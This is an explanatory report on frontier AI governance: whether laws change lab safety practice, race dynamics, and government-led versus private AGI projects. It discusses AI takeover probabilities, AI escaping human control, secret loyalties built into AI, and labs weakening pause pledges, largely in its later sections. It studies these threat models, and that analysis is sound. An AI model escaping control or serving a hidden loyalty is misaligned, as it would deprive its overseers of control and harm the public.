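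If these laws work, they should make safety practices at startups and large firms more alike. They would also widen the gap between companies and other types of institution, so institution type could become a better predictor.

#### Have the laws changed anything?

There is good evidence that the laws affect what companies write. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework. Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, soon after the EU code listed it as a systemic risk. OpenAI had stopped pre-release testing for persuasion risks in April 2025, before the code appeared.

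Laws don't explain why some companies originally adopted frameworks. All five American companies in the AI Safety Index have one and the other four companies don't, but the American companies published theirs before any of these laws took effect. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 developers that had promised frameworks at or after the Seoul summit had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

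Signing the EU code is also a weak predictor of transparency. Signatories scored 11 points higher than other companies in the 2025 index, but signing explains only about 5.5% of the variance in scores, less than randomly assigned labels would explain on average. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code had much effect, because it came out halfway through their study and fines had not begun. The Act also requires little disclosure to the public. Mistral, which signed the code but has no public framework, could be giving regulators information that the public doesn't see.

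The laws may have encouraged companies to promise less. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise in that document becomes a legal duty. A cautious lawyer might advise leaving out a pledge to pause or putting it in a separate document. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their compliance frameworks separate from their broader safety policies. The laws' influence is only an inference from the timing, and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its pledge don't include legal risk.

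There is much less evidence that the laws change conduct. The state laws require frameworks to describe how a developer reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, but they don't require outside testing before that use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use, so it may have complied fully. The Illinois audits should give better evidence, but not until 2028.

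### Customers

Whether a company focuses on business customers explained 62% of the variance in the 2025 transparency scores, and it also helps predict how scores changed from 2024. Nine companies were scored in both years. Of the four that focus on business customers, IBM gained 31 points, Writer gained 16, and AI21 Labs and Amazon fell slightly. The other five fell by 5 to 37 points.

This comparison avoids some problems with the earlier evidence. IBM and Writer started the year close to Meta and Mistral, so they didn't rise merely because they had more room to improve. Of the five companies that fell, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted their own reports in both years, as the business-focused companies did.

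These changes fit the idea that business customers demand more information because they share a model's risks. But the evidence covers few companies, and one year's changes could reflect decisions by a handful of managers. The pattern also applies mainly to disclosure about how a company builds its models. IBM did much worse than OpenAI and Google on the White House commitments, so business customers don't seem to improve every safety practice.

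### Competition

The companies' own words are the best evidence that competition affects safety. Under its new policy, Anthropic will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's adjustment clause similarly depends on what a rival releases. In June 2026, both companies endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

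Competition is a plausible cause of the companies' retreat from their pledges, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the retreat it explains. Companies have an incentive to blame their rivals, since it makes a retreat look forced. They also already had rivals in 2023, when Anthropic made its original pledge. And all four companies that weakened their pledges compete with each other, so there is no similar company without competitors to compare them with.

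The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for hacking ability. The group alleges that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own rule, and that OpenAI evaded the rule. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while facing the same rivals, so competition doesn't always lead a company to release a model.

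Companies may also be imitating one another. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that others would copy its retreat. Meta replaced its framework six weeks after Anthropic dropped its pledge, but a large company may need longer than that to draft a new framework. OpenAI's change came ten months before Anthropic's, so it can't have been a response to version 3.0.

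### Capability

A model's capability can lead a developer to add safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that its latest model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The protections included classifiers that block dangerous requests, as well as better security for the model's weights. Anthropic's policy had tied these safeguards to capability in advance, and its institution type, leaders and main competitors had not changed, so this is fairly strong evidence that capability caused it to add them.

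The same policy also shows how growing capability can weaken a commitment. A promise about distant models is easy to make but harder to keep once those models arrive. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since doing so might require a pause. Growing capability therefore seems to increase safety investment while the next safeguard is manageable, and to give developers a reason to weaken or avoid their own rules when it isn't.

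Companies may also become more secretive as their models become more capable. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. But capability alone doesn't reliably predict whether a company has a safety framework. Cohere, Magic and Naver have published frameworks although they don't lead the field, while DeepSeek, whose models are much closer to the frontier, has not published one.

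### Leadership

Leaders make many of these decisions, but there is little evidence that knowing who leads a company helps to predict them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had the same chief executives when they made their pause pledges as when they weakened them. Elon Musk controlled xAI before and after its fall in the AI Safety Index. A leader who stays in place can't explain a change unless something else, such as a new rival or a more powerful model, changes that leader's mind.

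Leaders' public statements don't help much in predicting safety practice either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google was largely uncooperative on AI policy despite the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. They saw a similar gap at xAI, which said little about regulation although Elon Musk had personally supported an earlier California safety bill.

Meta is the best example of leadership predicting safety practice. The reviewers thought it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it reshuffled its AI leaders, and it rose from sixth place to fourth in the index. However, California's law took effect during the same period and required Meta to publish a detailed framework. The new leaders may have made Meta more careful, but the law would have required the framework under the old leaders too.

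## How much does it matter whose system arrives first?

Some people join AI companies because they want a careful developer to reach AGI before a careless one. Others would rather a government got there first. Both groups assume that who gets there first will strongly affect what happens next. That depends on how far ahead the first developer is, how free it is to follow its own judgement, and how much the competing developers differ in how careful they are.

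### When the winner's identity matters

Arriving first matters only if the developer's lead lasts long enough to shape what follows. If a rival matches its system within weeks, the rival's mistakes will soon matter as much as its own. A small lead could grow quickly if AI systems speed up AI research and cause an "intelligence explosion". According to *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, the first developer's power would then depend on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how little the developer relies on outside suppliers. But bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up, leaving the first developer with little special influence.

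Theft could also end a lead quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for changing how the US protects frontier AI research, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, an American company's lead over China may last only as long as China takes to copy the company's work.

Whose system arrives first matters only if the contenders also differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the risk of AI taking over ranges from 7%, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75%, if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The difference comes mostly from political will and available time, so the same company could face either risk, depending on when and where it builds its system.

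Finally, the winner must be free to act on its own judgement. A careful company might plan to pause, but its government could take over the project and order it to continue. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to keep decisive power, because its government can monitor it and step in. A government project doesn't have that problem, but other countries could threaten war or withhold the equipment needed to make chips.

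#### A simple formula

These conditions can be combined in a formula:

Importance of who is first = *p* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *p* is the chance that the first developer's choices decide the outcome, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the chances that each of two contenders would cause a catastrophe if it came first.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the first developer has a long enough lead, and an 80% chance that a developer with such a lead is free to use it as it chooses. Then *p* is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If a careful contender has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 30% risk, replacing a careless winner with a careful one would lower the overall risk by 0.4 × (30 − 10), or 8 percentage points.

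Few people can choose the winner, though. A policy that raised the careful developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points, at the careless developer's expense, would lower the risk by only 0.8 percentage points. If the policy also sped up the race, it might do more harm than good.

#### If we know only the type

Another example has four contenders: two large firms, with risks of 10% and 30%, and two startups, with risks of 12% and 32%. Which large firm wins still matters a great deal, since their risks differ by 20 points. But someone who knows only the winner's type would expect a 20% risk from a large firm and a 22% risk from a startup. With the same *p* of 0.4, learning the type changes the expected risk by 0.8 points, a tenth of the earlier figure.

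Institution type explains about 1% of the variance in risk in this example, close to the 1.2% it explained in the AI Safety Index. The true difference in risk between types could be larger, because the index measures practices rather than catastrophes and leaves out defence agencies.

### How a race makes every team less careful

The formula treats each contender's risk as fixed, but competition can raise it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

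Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

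Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But lower safety also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* if the team wins. Each of the *n* teams wins one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is greater than 1,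 every team chooses total safety.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the hostility between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and a hostility of 0.5, it chooses 0.6. The runner-up would value the leader's victory at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth no more to it than losing, so it doesn't try. With the same hostility but a lead of only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2.

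The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* set at 1. The figures are the chances of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 2 teams, hostility 1 | 5 teams, hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The risk falls as *μ* rises, since skill then matters more than cutting corners.

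Adding teams occasionally reduces the risk. If teams know only their own capability, hostility is 0.5 and *μ* is 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The teams in this model differ in capability but not in preferences or type, so the race alone makes them careless. When nobody knows anyone's capability, all the teams choose the same safety level. The difference *r*₂ − *r*₁ is then zero, and it doesn't matter who wins. Even so, the chance of disaster with five very hostile teams is 80%. Cutting the number of teams to two would lower it to 50%, whichever two remained.

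The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that no regulator intervenes and that teams can't agree to slow down together. In practice, a developer might discover a training method that is both safer and faster, or lose customers because its product is unreliable.

#### Other evidence on races

A newer model, in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, gives a similar result about the number of competitors. Companies in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. When the potential market is large enough, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

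People also behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game of at least five rounds. Each round, they chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. After five rounds without setbacks, a player who always chose unsafe development would lead one who always chose safe development by 2.5 steps.

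Participants tended to make fewer unsafe choices when they were ahead, while falling behind gave them a continuing reason to take risks. Their appetite for risk didn't fully explain their choices. This suggests that a developer's care could depend on its position in the race as well as on its character or type. But the participants risked only their own progress, whereas an AI developer also endangers other people, which might make it more or less careful.

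Changing the rewards of the race might help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' race model with a windfall clause, in which companies promise to share extremely large profits. Sharing means a company loses less if a rival wins, so it should have much the same effect as reducing hostility.

### Should a government lead the project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for a US government project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares letting a startup develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He suggests that AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing, and doesn't insist on outright nationalisation.

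He argues that no private company could protect its models from the full efforts of Chinese intelligence, because doing so would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only a government can provide. He also argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armies for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

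Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies would find it hard to slow down together for safety. A single project, he argues, could use part of its lead for precautions, such as delaying a training run by three months if test results looked ambiguous.

The race model partly supports this argument, because merging companies reduces the number of teams. But if merging also made the United States and China more hostile, much of the benefit would disappear. Suppose five teams with a hostility of 0.5 became two teams with a hostility of 1. The chance of disaster would fall only from 60% to 50% if teams knew nobody's capability, and not at all if they knew everyone's.

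In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a national race would be a serious mistake because the United States might lose, the race could lead to war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American crash programme could provoke it into doing so.

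It is also unclear whether a government project would be careful. Self-oversight worked well for the US Navy's reactors but badly at the nuclear weapons sites, and the Pentagon's recent cuts to independent testing are not encouraging. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks startups would be worse.

Other critics object to government control in principle. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that new technologies repeatedly prompt calls for central control in the name of safety and other goals. Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". An article in Lawfare supports a large national effort but argues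 that the Apollo space programme is a better model than the Manhattan Project, which was too narrowly focused.

### How likely is a government-led project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. Here, AI research means work on algorithms and model designs, not the design of better chips.

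A project counts as "government-led" only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, acquires the finished model, and controls its use. Regulating a company or buying its model later doesn't count. The 34% estimate applies only if the system first appears in the United States by 2035, so it isn't the overall chance that a government-led project will succeed by that date.

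The participants were very uncertain. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion hardly changed their estimates. The policy experts gave an average of 40% and the forecasters 28%.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
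| Company compelled by law | 3% |

If the government did lead, participants gave a 46% chance that a military or intelligence agency would control the project. Multiplying this by the 34% chance that the government leads gives roughly a 16% chance that such an agency would control the first system, under the same assumptions. That is high enough to make the shortage of evidence about how defence agencies handle frontier AI a serious problem.

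The participants also saw data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the earlier AI developments, so a forecast based on history depends heavily on whether frontier AI is more like a megaproject or more like earlier AI.

*Soft Nationalization* considers a single consolidated project unlikely because frontier AI, unlike nuclear research in the 1940s, has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. The paper predicts that the government will instead gain influence over the companies gradually, through many policies.

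Events in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Lichtenberg reports that in June, Trump asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release, and that he later said the government might buy stakes in the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund.

In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force would build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. Its first official meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

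None of these steps has given the government the power to start and stop training. They could still limit a company's freedom to act, so they could affect the formula's *p* even if no government-led project ever begins.

### One Western project or several?

A project that merged the West's AI companies would stop them racing each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that it would also remove some healthy competition. Rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products.

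The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time for precautions. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a bigger organisation might be slower and less inventive. It might also be politically difficult to pause a project that politicians had created to beat China, however far ahead it was.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. The project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would attract more determined attacks.

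Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. There would be fewer independent experts who could expose wrongdoing. Someone could more easily build a secret loyalty into the AI, so that it served one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The project also wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so it could leave the rest of the world with much weaker AI. Forethought's best guess is that merging projects into one would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain.

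This conclusion depends on how dangerous the race between Western companies is. If the race greatly raises the risk of losing control of AI, ending it might be worth some concentration of power. Forethought thinks regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. But while new laws have clearly changed what companies write, it is unclear so far whether they have changed what companies do.

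The number of systems matters as well as the number of companies. *The Polarity Problem* considers a case where each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If ten developers built AGIs independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was good, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten were. Several systems are therefore safer than one if a single good AGI can protect people from the rest, but more dangerous if a single bad AGI can cause a catastrophe by itself.

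### A coalition of governments

If an intelligence explosion were large enough, the first project might in effect become a world government. It could automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a similar system. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments.

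It argues against companies because nobody designed their governance for political power. After building AGI, a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it. Otherwise, control could pass to the largest shareholders, who represent a small fraction of society. Several governments could also check one another if one became authoritarian.

Forethought suggests a temporary arrangement, so that people could design a permanent one later with AI's help. It would give each member country a fixed, weighted share of the votes. Equal votes per person would be risky because AGI might allow rapid population growth, including of digital people, so a country could take control by multiplying its citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, giving them less reason to steal the model or attack the project.

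These proposals are tentative and apply only to what becomes more desirable if the first project might turn into a world government. A coalition would also take time to negotiate, so if AGI arrived within a few years, one country or company might build it before the others had agreed on their votes.

### Companies with owners around the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the race model, favours having companies develop AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies do so under government safety rules, while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government would promise not to seize the companies, but it could still stop them from releasing unsafe products or developing more advanced models.

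Bostrom's main reason is that property rights are old and fairly reliable, while a new international body might fail or never form. Widespread share ownership would also give powerful people a personal interest in keeping the arrangement. China, for example, could invest in an American company and gain from its success. In the race model, that would lower *e*, because a rival's victory would no longer be a complete loss.

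Bostrom also disputes that a national project would be fairer. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised project would leave out everyone else. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). An American project owned equally by all citizens would score about 0.96 worldwide, while global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and equal ownership among Americans is itself an optimistic assumption.

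But owning shares isn't the same as having control. In one of Bostrom's examples, each ordinary share carries one vote and each founder's share could carry 1,000. With 1,000 ordinary shares for every founder's share, the founders would own about 0.1% of the company and have half the votes. Anthropic's founders already have a similar arrangement.

A government's promise not to seize a company may not last either. It might hold in normal times but fail when AGI makes the company worth seizing. Lichtenberg quotes Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, telling other technology leaders that "we're going to be nationalized". Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if investors abandon them.

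The plan leaves most of the work on accidents to regulators. Shareholders might want a careful company because a catastrophe would hurt them too, but each would bear only a small part of the harm, and many would also want the profits from a quick release.

### Careful companies at the frontier

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists four ways to reduce risk: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and "successful-but-careful AI projects." It acknowledges that many people concerned about AI risk assume such projects do more harm than good.

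The argument for these projects is that a careful company with frontier models can study new dangers early, show that precautions are affordable and influence regulation. If it wins the race, it can use its lead to make its system safer. The main objection is that the company is another competitor and may make the others rush. It may also become less careful as the race goes on, as four leading companies did when they weakened their pledges to pause.

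In the race model, a careful team is unlikely to win unless it is far more capable than its rivals. With *μ* and hostility both at 1, four teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.25. If a fifth team insisted on total safety and the others didn't react, it could win only with a capability at least 0.75 above its best rival's, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would win about once in 5,000 races.

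Real companies may do better than this, because skill probably matters more than in the example and precautions probably slow them down less. A careful company might also affect safety without winning, for example by developing a method that its competitors adopt. It also wouldn't necessarily be slow at every stage. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that, in some circumstances, a developer should accept some risk of losing control early on so that it has more time to make a later handover to AI safe.

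Supporting a careful company therefore makes most sense if it is already a serious contender and outsiders can check whether it stays careful. Outsiders can infer almost nothing about either condition from whether the company is a startup or a large firm.

### Safety features for a central project

Someone who opposes a centralized AGI project may still want it to be safe if it happens. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features in case the US government takes over AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should.

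Several of these measures would help bad news reach people who can act on it. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability from an agreed list. These reporting thresholds would be well below the level of danger that requires a pause. Staff could also raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

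One precedent is a US system for urgent intelligence warnings, which began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time it took for critical information to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Other features concern who can stop the work. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve major steps such as training a new model. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The remaining features are preparation for diplomatic crises, work on ways to verify international agreements, and limits on how much authority AI systems have over research.

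This plan addresses the main weakness of self-oversight, because the people trying to finish the system couldn't approve every step themselves. But the board's power would depend on politicians who might be desperate to beat China. Forethought raises the harder problem that a project that had gained enormous power might ignore its checks and balances. Those checks would therefore have to work before the project became that powerful.

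Most of these features don't require a government. A company could give a board the power to stop training, and a coalition of countries could use the same reporting rules. These features would probably predict a project's safety better than the type of institution running it.

### Losing control and seizing power

An AI system could escape human control, or its builder could use an obedient system to seize power. A developer that is good at preventing one of these catastrophes may be worse at preventing the other.

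The table gives an illustrative comparison. The builder can seize power only if it keeps control of its AI, so the third column is the chance that the builder keeps control multiplied by the chance that it then abuses that control.

| Developer | Loses control | Keeps control and seizes power | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20% | 80% × 5% = 4% | 24% |
| Government project | 10% | 90% × 20% = 18% | 28% |

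The government project is half as likely to lose control of its system but has the higher total risk. If better checks and balances halved its chance of abusing an obedient system from 20% to 10%, its total risk would fall to 19% and it would become the safer choice. Someone who believes a dictatorship is less bad than permanent loss of control to AI might prefer the government project even without those checks.

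We can't fill in this table with real evidence. A company could also be more likely than a government to seize power, since its chief executive may face fewer legal and political limits than a president. Aschenbrenner and Forethought both worry about this. But a government already has an army and police, and secrecy can weaken the institutions meant to restrain it. Bostrom notes that only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

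The two risks also call for different precautions. Testing whether an AI obeys its operators helps prevent loss of control, but an AI that obeys one person perfectly would pass. Preventing a seizure of power requires outsiders to know whose instructions the system follows and who can change them. Developers can still keep the model's weights secret, which helps prevent theft whoever builds it, but secrecy about who controls the model mainly protects the people in charge.
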